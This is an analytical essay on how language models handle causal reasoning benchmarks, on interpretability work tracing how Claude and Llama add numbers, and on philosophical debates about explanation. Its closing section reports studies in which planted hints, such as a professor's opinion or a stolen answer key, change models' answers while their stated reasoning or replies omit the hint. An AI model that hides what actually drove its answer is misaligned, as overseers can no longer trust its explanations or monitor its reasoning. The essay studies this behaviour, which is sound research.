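Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, the best-known test of this kind, in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as having a causal graph, a query about it, a program that calculates the correct answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. The queries cover all three of Pearl's levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that CLadder's roughly 10,000 questions were very difficult for the models of the time.

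In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software and gave them to old and new language models. They also trained a random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it only crude features of each question, such as its length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether the word "increase" appeared.

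| Percentage correct | All questions | Average effect of an intervention | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

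The random forest does no causal reasoning, so its score of 87 per cent suggests that the test can be passed without it. In questions about the average effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer, and the rest of the question can be ignored. Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, making the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned its patterns from their training text.

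The test seems indisputably flawed, but the evidence about the models is more mixed than this conclusion implies. A sound reasoner who never saw the graph would also compare the two probabilities, having nothing better to use, and would usually be right. Deleting the graph therefore mostly shows that it is rarely needed to answer CLadder's questions. Scoring above chance without the numbers is also less suspicious than it looks, since Clarke and colleagues found that the story behind a question is often enough to predict the answer.

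The last two columns of the table fit the shortcut theory badly. Collider bias is the misleading association that appears when someone selects cases by a common effect. If a hospital admits people for either flu or a broken leg, its patients without a broken leg are more likely to have flu, though neither condition affects the other. In CLadder's collider bias questions, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not, and the random forest gets them all right. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 30 per cent of them wrong, so it apparently hasn't reliably learned either the shortcut or the causal principle. Deterministic counterfactuals ask what would have happened if one event in a chain had been different. On these, the random forest does no better than chance, while the two reasoning models get more than 93 per cent right. The reasoning models therefore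 aren't using the pattern that Clarke and colleagues found, though they may be using a subtler one.

Reciting facts about the world can't explain the scores either. On the original CLadder sets, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1 per cent on questions with nonsense words and 95.2 per cent on questions whose causal links contradict common sense. These scores are about the same as its score on the ordinary questions, whereas the parrots conjecture, taken literally, predicts that they would be lower.

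### Longer counterfactuals, and causes from correlations

Clarke and colleagues' best evidence against the models comes from *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names and five to nine events each. A typical question describes a chain of events, some of which need two causes together, then asks whether the last event would occur if the first had not. Half of the answers are yes, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored close to that. The random forest, carried over from CLadder, scored 79 per cent.

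This result is startling and hard to reconcile with what Chen and colleagues found using much older models. GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent when simply asked, but 89.4 per cent when the researchers guided it through five stages: extract the causal links, work out what the observed facts imply, make the hypothetical change, trace its consequences forwards, and check the result. Since an older model can do this with guidance, newer ones are unlikely to lack the ability altogether.

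The way the questions are asked may be part of the problem. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, but "Would Y occur if not X?" has a definite answer only if the reader assumes that nothing outside the story can cause Y. A model that works without that assumption may answer no every time and score exactly 50. Something similar happened in the earlier study, where GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference got 97.75 per cent of 200 questions right, but they took four hours and had practice examples and detailed guidelines first, and nobody has shown how well they would have done without that preparation.

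*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), also by Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can infer the causal graph itself. It introduces Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems about which causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, A and B must both be causes of C, because any other arrangement of arrows would make A and B correlate. If A and B do correlate, but not among cases with the same value of C, several graphs fit and the direction of the arrows remains unknown.

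*Brain in a Vat* (2023) reports that the models of that year did little better than chance on Corr2Cause. Extra training on the problems helped only while the variable names and phrasing stayed close to the training examples, as would be expected of models repeating learned patterns. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues split each problem into a fixed series of smaller questions that follow the steps of a standard algorithm. All five models they tried improved, and the gains held when variables were renamed and questions reworded. As with CounterBench, the models could carry out the steps but did not combine them without prompting.

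The best models have overcome several of the failures seen in 2023. They can handle short causal chains, invented names and counterintuitive stories when the question states the causal graph. But unlike a person who understood the problem, recent models still change their answers in response to irrelevant wording, at least when they answer without much reasoning. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one question a hundred times, and it was right every time. When they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with other variables, it was right in only 8 per cent of runs.

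This evidence counts against the strict version of the kind reading, according to which a network trained on associations can answer only questions about associations. It gives much less support to the claim that models reason about causes as an expert does. Questions built like the zelk pair, with the same numbers and one arrow reversed, would be a better test than CLadder because no single shortcut would answer both correctly.

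### People and models on the same judgements

A score of 94 per cent is hard to interpret unless we know how people score, and people are not very good at causal questions. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 New York University students who had made the same 11 judgements in an earlier experiment. Each judgement concerned two independent causes of one effect, in a story about weather, the economy or society. The stories gave no probabilities, so no answer was strictly correct, and the researchers looked instead for patterns that any sensible set of answers should have.

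One such pattern is explaining away. If a patient has an ulcer, finding *Helicobacter pylori* should lower the suspicion that ibuprofen caused it, and a negative breath test should raise it. On average, learning that the second cause was absent instead of present raised the students' estimate for the first by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models showed a much larger difference. The students also let the presence of one cause influence their estimate of the other before they knew anything about the effect, although the two were supposed to be independent. Most models did not make this mistake, but only a year earlier, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, had found that all four models they tested made it to some degree.

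It would be too quick to conclude that the models reason better. Dettki and colleagues summarised each set of answers with a formula for the chance of the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause, because of something the story doesn't mention. The students' answers implied a larger role for unmentioned causes than most models' answers did.

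That can account for much of the students' weak explaining away. Suppose each cause is present in half of all cases and has a strength of 0.8. If *b* is 0, an effect without the second cause must be due to the first, and the difference in the estimates is 0.45. If *b* is 0.5, the difference shrinks to 0.12, close to the students' figure. Someone who suspects that the story leaves things out would be right to answer roughly as the students did. This does not excuse the other mistake, because unmentioned causes of the effect would not make the two stated causes depend on each other. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions never specified whether to consider other causes.

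Considering only the stated causes is right in a logic exercise but can be a serious mistake in medicine, where a doctor may need to consider a cause nobody has mentioned, as Dhaliwal did with the toothpick.

The comparison is also limited because the students weren't experts in anything relevant, and only the models were tested on versions of the questions with random strings for names or with irrelevant sentences mixed in. These changes affected many models' answers, though less when the models reasoned step by step first. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers across all versions.

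### Learning causes from books

Most of what a language model knows about ibuprofen may come from repeating its sources, but the same is true of a physician, who has never watched the drug block an enzyme. The physician read about the mechanism, passed an examination on it and has relied on it since.

Zečević and colleagues distinguish understanding, which they associate with learning from physical measurements, from mere knowledge, which can come from an encyclopedia. By that standard, almost no doctor understands much of medicine. They partly concede this when they remark that people, too, recall that higher places are colder instead of consulting the data. The source of a causal belief can't disqualify a model unless it also disqualifies most experts.

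A better objection is that a language model may not judge what it reads as a good medical student does. The student trusts a textbook more than an advertisement, notices when two sources conflict, and gives up a claim when its source turns out to be unreliable. Training text mixes true and false causal claims, as Zečević and colleagues point out, and the task of predicting the next word does not in itself reward claims for being true. But this is a matter of degree. Medical students learned for years that bacteria eat glucose, and language models can compare sources when asked. A model would be using testimony much as a careful person does if it could say what a claim rests on and change its conclusions when that support failed, instead of repeating whichever claim was most common.

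All testimony about ibuprofen ultimately depends on people who gave the drug to some patients and not to others, or who measured what it did to the enzyme. An expert can sometimes do this work herself, which is a more plausible advantage over a language model than the way she learned the rest of what she knows.

A written case contains only what someone chose to record, while a physician can observe the patient directly. She can press on the abdomen, notice a smell of alcohol or decide to ask about dental work. AMIE can choose its own questions, but it depends on what patients type. A physician can also intervene, for example by stopping ibuprofen and testing the patient's blood two months later. An AI agent working on software can intervene by changing one line of a program and running it again, but in medicine it can usually only recommend that someone else intervene.

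Analysing other people's data falls between reading and experimenting, and Zečević and colleagues thought the language models of 2023 could not do it. *CausalDS* (2026) ranks AI agents on causal problems in data science. GPT-6 has a pass rate of 96 per cent in one of its rankings, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 90 against 69 per cent in another. These agents do more than recite what they have read, but statistical skill alone would not have explained the asthma pattern.

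Finally, experts who learn a patient's outcome can correct their explanation of that case and perhaps of the next similar one. A language model can revise its answer about a case when someone reports the result, but its weights don't change until its developers retrain it. The experts' advantage is easy to overstate, however, because many never learn what happened to their patients. Outcomes can also mislead those who do, as the asthma records misled the networks, unless someone varies the treatment or knows why it varied.

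## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Most of the tests so far have concerned explanations of the world, such as why a patient is ill or whether morv makes prum more likely. People can also ask a language model to explain its own output. Addition is a good test of such explanations, because everyone agrees on the right answer and researchers have looked inside a language model as it added.

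The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic's researchers published two papers on it the following March. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to the sum 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked the model for the sum, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

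This is the method schools teach, and it correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model.

### Building a copy that people can read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention moves information between tokens, and units called neurons then process each token separately. Looking at single neurons reveals little, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons.

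Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to do the neurons' work with parts that are easier to read. These parts are features, patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input. The second network receives the same numbers as the neurons in each layer, activates some of its features, and uses them to predict what the neurons will pass on. Training reduces this total:

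*L* = Σ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

Here *y* is the neurons' real output in a layer, *ŷ* is the prediction, and Σ sums the squared errors over all layers. The penalty keeps most features inactive most of the time, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. *λ* sets how much accuracy to give up for this. The largest version for Claude had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and its predictions had an error of about 22 per cent.

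Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small test model with 18 layers, and it chose the same next token as that model for only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the features missed and hold attention at the values it had in the original. These corrections force the copy's output on that prompt to match exactly, so the match does not show that both models reach the answer in the same way.

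The researchers next draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output on that one prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the feature it comes from multiplied by the weight of the connection. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In the toy network for ulcers, the hidden unit would have one arrow of strength 2 from ibuprofen and one of strength 6 from black stools, for a total input of 8.

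Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the parts that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of features and other points in the graph to a tenth, while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features into boxes.

### The paths to 95

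For addition, the researchers could check their labels thoroughly. They gave Claude all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which problems activated each feature.

One path through the graph computes the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.

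Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only has to be roughly right. An estimate of 98 would also lead to 95, though one of 89 would lead to 85. Each path makes some answers more likely than others, and both make 95 more likely. Claude has no separate step that looks for the closest number. This description leaves out a path of intermediate precision in Ameisen and colleagues' graph.

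The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The network needs an intermediate step like this because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot recognise every pair that makes 5 while excluding all others. A feature becomes active when its total input exceeds a threshold. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, their inputs together would exceed twice the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of them would also activate the feature, although neither makes 5.

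No step in this description corresponds to carrying the 1. Someone who adds by the school method must add the ones before she can settle the tens, but Claude estimates the size of the sum from both whole numbers without first working out the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 that Claude gave in the conversation about its method and found the same features involved, so the different form of the question had not made the model switch to carrying.

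Claude's account is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The rest is plausible but doesn't describe how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe how people add. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it produced the right tokens, without any text describing how to use those weights.

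In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Grimsley discusses an older system with a similar fault. One network played the video game Frogger, and a second, trained on human players' explanations of their own moves, produced reasons for the first network's moves. Grimsley objects that the second network gives a possible reason for a move, not the actual one. With Claude, a single network produced both the sum and the explanation, but that did not make the explanation more accurate.

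### Changing the network to test the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of chosen features in Claude itself and looked at the effect. They usually flipped the sign of a feature's activity.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit became inactive, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly unchanged. Claude confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had kept the estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the estimate but didn't affect the last digit.

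The independence of the two paths is better evidence than the 98, because a person who carried would also get 98 from 39 + 59. A better test would replace the 6 and 9 with a pair that needs no carrying, such as 1 and 2. The school method would then give 8 tens and 3 ones, or 83. If Claude works as the graph suggests, it should answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

Lindsey and colleagues found more support in text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the year Claude predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. A circuit (a set of connected features) they had found in a bare sum thus helped them predict the effect of a change in a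 different setting, which counts in favour of the complexity reading.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample that captures only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

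Attention causes many of the failures. The graphs show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why it moves there. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the interesting fact that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word also came after "Aunt".

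In other cases the features miss too much of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and Claude refused it. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was uninterpreted error, so they could not trace how Claude had recognised the request. A graph also shows only active features, though an inactive one may matter more. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invented an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive.

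The replacement model may also work differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over later layers.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Before they plotted all 10,000 sums, Ameisen and colleagues thought the feature for 6 and 9 recognised any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible case for a medical diagnosis or a refusal, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch. The graph for 36 + 59 is also incomplete. The researchers left out features they considered necessary but dull, such as those that recognise a mathematical problem, and they don't know how Claude works out that a journal reference calls for addition.

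### Addition on circles

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described addition in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released with its weights open to the public. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* locates the addition in layer 18 of that model. The model represents a number as positions on several circles, each of which gives the remainder when the number is divided by 2, 5, 10 or 100. It adds on each circle separately, and the sum 36 + 59 would go as follows:

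| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Adding on a circle means adding angles. On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

The circle of 100 seems to make the others unnecessary, but Goodfire's researchers think it may be too imprecise on its own, because neighbouring numbers lie close together on it. The circle of 2 can then help tell 95 from 94 and 96. The researchers regard the question as open.

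Llama uses the same method to add months. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to make 14, and turns 14 into February. The researchers tested this by moving the sum along all the circles at once while the model answered a question about months, and its answer changed accordingly. They had to make the circles' activity many times stronger than normal to get this effect, so they call their account compelling but incomplete.

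This need not conflict with what Anthropic's researchers found, even though the models differ. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, as one of Claude's paths does, and an imprecise circle of 100 would give an estimate of size. Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that the features they found in Claude resembled circles that earlier research had found in other models. But some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit on circles.

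### The same sum at three levels

The most detailed description of how a language model computes a sum is the full computational trace, which lists every multiplication. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and multiplies by nearly all of them for each token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to work through a single token.

The circuit in Claude is much shorter and fits in a diagram with about a dozen boxes. In one sentence, the model estimated the size of the sum, found the last digit separately, and combined the two.

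The one-sentence account makes contrastive explanation easy. Claude answered 95 rather than 94 because of the path for the last digit, and 95 rather than 85 because of the estimate. The trace contains the information behind both explanations, but nobody could find it by reading the trace. But only the trace would give the exact effect of any change to the network. Nobody could have predicted from the sentence that reversing the features for 9 would produce 91.

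"It carried the 1" is a short, familiar explanation of how a language model adds two numbers. To choose between this and other short explanations, researchers need a test of whether a simple causal model is true of a large network. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple model passes if changing its parts has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the network.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in a certain hidden unit, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but replaces the value in that unit with the value it had for 4, 5, 6. If the researcher is right, this changes the subtotal from 4 to 9, so the network should add 9 and 5 and output 14 instead of 9.

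The swap can expose a mistake that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose the unit really holds the sum of the second and third numbers. The network still adds perfectly, but after the swap it adds its first number, 1, to 5 + 6 and outputs 12. If the unit plays no part in the calculation, the output remains 9. A single result of 14 is only partial evidence, because the simple model must agree with the network on all inputs to count as a causal abstraction.

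Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which Claude normally answers with Austin. When they suppressed Claude's features for Texas and activated those for California, taken from a question about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude identifies the state as a step toward naming its capital, although they also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

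By this standard, the one-sentence account of addition is well supported but unproved. The researchers tested only a few of the possible changes, and they usually changed a whole group of features together. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The answer of 91 also does not fit the one-sentence account.

Finding the right simple model is difficult. A researcher has to guess which parts of the network match which steps, and the Stanford AI Lab notes that the number of possible matches in a large network is astronomical. An apparent success also doesn't rule out other explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and published mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other.

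### Whether complexity can defeat an explanation

Philosophers have argued about whether the trace of a large network is an explanation at all. In 2021 Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher proposed the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that complexity alone doesn't make anything unexplainable. They start with Hempel's kind of explanation, in which laws and particular facts imply the event. Replacing one law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it makes the argument tedious, but the conclusion still follows. They argue that, in the same way, a list of all the weights in an image classifier, together with the image, implies the label the classifier will give.

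The toy network strongly supports Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's thesis. Its short calculation explains why the output is 0.88. If the network grew one weight at a time, it would be hard to say which added weight stopped the calculation from being an explanation. However, they do not claim that a very long explanation would be a good one.

The philosopher Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. He says the thesis is false if it means that people can always state a true description of those causes, and he gives two main reasons for thinking they can't with deep networks.

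Anyone who has a network's file can read its weights, even if training could have produced many other sets that predict equally well. That possibility is therefore a weak argument that nobody can verify which set is in use. Llama's weights, for example, are free to download. Patients and customers usually have no such access, but the reason is secrecy rather than complexity.

Páez's other, better reason is that even a person who can see every weight can't say how an input relates to the output, because its effect depends on the values of all the other inputs through too many steps to follow. The addition circuit overcomes this problem for one narrow task, because it shows how a final 6 affects the answer. It offers little help with the three quarters of prompts for which the graphs gave no satisfying insight.

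Páez also considers talk of causes inside a network only an analogy, because its units pass each other numbers, not the physical marks that Salmon required. But he thinks an account like Woodward's would suit networks better. Under that account, the features for 6 helped cause the 95, since changing them changed the answer.

Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand a system. He judges understanding by what someone can do, such as predicting what would happen if things were different, repairing the system, or gaming it. What counts as understanding depends on the person and the purpose, and a simplified account may help even if it is not strictly true. The one-sentence account does well by this standard, because someone who knows it could predict that swapping one pair of digits for another would turn 1995 into 1998. A computer could make the same prediction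 from the trace, but the trace would give a person no idea what to expect. Claude's story about carrying would help a child learn to add, but it would mislead an engineer trying to repair Claude.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an explanation can exist if nobody can use it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher say it can, and Páez thinks this makes the claim uninteresting. Researchers cannot determine from either answer how far to simplify.

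Grimsley is more pessimistic about causal explanations. He argues that people can't take in the causal relations among so many units. He also extends the doubt about surgical interventions from attention to the whole network, because each unit's value is entangled with all the rest. That doubt is wrong about what researchers can physically do, since a programmer can set one value in a network while holding others fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention.

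A weaker form of the objection still holds. Researchers can't change just one function of a neuron that has several, and the features they change instead come from a second network that they trained. The changes are also often extreme. Goodfire pushed Llama's circles far beyond their normal range, and Ameisen and colleagues reversed features that would ordinarily be active or inactive. A network's behaviour in a state it never normally enters is uncertain evidence of how it usually works. Swapping in a value from another real input, as in the example with three numbers, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

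Grimsley is more hopeful about non-causal explanations, including mathematical ones. The argument about sums of 5 is a small success of this kind. It shows, without intervening on the network, why a network built this way needs a step between reading two numbers and detecting their sum, whatever its weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position between Páez and the defenders of the indefeasibility thesis. They call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and accept it as valid because it concerns the network itself, refers to real parts of it, follows the causes step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. But they deny that it is a good explanation. They judge explanations by what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they collect from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They consider simplicity,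 fruitfulness and being hard to vary especially important.

We can measure simplicity by the length of the explanation. Llama's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a trace adds to that, while the account of Claude is one sentence long. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts things that nobody used in constructing it. A trace of 36 + 59 predicts nothing about 37 + 59, but the circuit applies to other sums and even to journal references.

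An explanation is hard to vary if small edits make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score:

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation *E* gives to the observed data, and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. The trace fails this test because slightly changing a single weight usually doesn't affect the network's performance. The test also counts against adding exceptions to a simple account until it fits. A special rule for suppressed nines could make the account fit the 91, but the rule would lengthen the account and probably predict nothing else.

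It seems right to call the trace a valid but poor explanation, because a longer calculation is still a calculation, but nobody asks for one. Explaining the network therefore also requires simplifying it, and a researcher has to find a short account that remains true when someone changes the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuits generally do badly at unifying different tasks, because researchers mostly study each circuit alone. The feature that Claude uses for both sums and journal references is an encouraging exception.

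For explanations of the output, then, addition is the best evidence so far for the complexity reading. It is also an unusually favourable case, because people already had the ideas, such as rounding and last digits, that the researchers needed to recognise what they saw inside Claude. A network that had learned something people have no concept of would be a harder test of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand what networks learn.

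Claude described its method wrongly, apparently because it had no connection between how it adds and how it learned to talk about adding. Complexity does not explain the error, since an accurate sentence about an estimate and a last digit would be as short as the false one about carrying, and Claude could easily have written it.

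## Stated reasons checked against actual influences, in models and in people

Researchers had to look inside Claude to show that its account of its addition was wrong, which is slow work. A faster test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to add something to a question that should not affect the answer, confirm that it did, and check whether the stated reasons mention it. Psychologists have used versions of this test on people since at least 1931, so researchers can use it to compare a model's explanations of its output with people's explanations of their own decisions.

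Suppose an experimenter describes the woman with the bleeding ulcer to a language model, including the ibuprofen and the clear breath test, and asks it to choose the cause from four options. It chooses ibuprofen. In a new conversation, the experimenter repeats the question but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is *Helicobacter pylori*. The model now chooses the bacterium and explains that it is common and that breath tests sometimes miss it. This explanation is plausible and may be entirely true, but it omits the professor's opinion. That opinion is why the model changed its answer, since it was the only difference between the two conversations.

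### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompts either by suggesting an answer or by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). On 13 sets of reasoning problems, these changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

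Developers have since trained reasoning models to write much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

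In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model was asked 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Five were written: a professor's opinion, a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, a tag that looked like part of an answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The sixth added no text but moved the wrong answer to position (A).

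The five written hints switched the answer to the one they suggested in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young then graded the chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models voted on the texts where it found none.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
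|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer-key tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude as judge, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not do consistently better. With the word search, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent. The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned it, but Claude judged that only about half openly relied on it. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reaches C has mentioned the hint without acknowledging its effect.

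The results for DeepSeek-R1 depend heavily on the method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young's figure for R1 is 75 per cent with Claude as judge and 95 per cent with the word search, while the Anthropic team's is 39 per cent. Young attributes his higher figures partly to his more explicit hints, and thinks the model may also have been updated. All these studies found that R1 sometimes omits an influence, but none has established how often it does so in ordinary use.

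Some of the apparent omissions may be due to chance, because a model that is unsure of an answer may choose differently the second time, and the test counts that change as an effect of the hint. Moving the wrong answer to position (A) changed only 186 of 5,976 answers, about 3 per cent, which is a rough ceiling for chance changes. If they were as common with the hint about an earlier answer, they would account for 186 of its 650 changes, and the acknowledgement rate for the rest could be about 50 per cent rather than 35.5. Chance matters much less for the hints that changed thousands of answers.

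Users often see the final answer but not the chain of thought. Young again counted telltale words and found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a one-line reply leaves out nearly everything, which may explain the gap he describes as systematic suppression. Still, someone who reads only the reply could miss an influence that was plain in the reasoning.

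*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025. The models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of ordinary trials. This figure can't be compared with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, even those where the hint had no effect. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored made no significant difference.

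Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time. He concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But each hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it by rereading the question. Saying yes afterwards is therefore weak evidence of what influenced the model's original answer.

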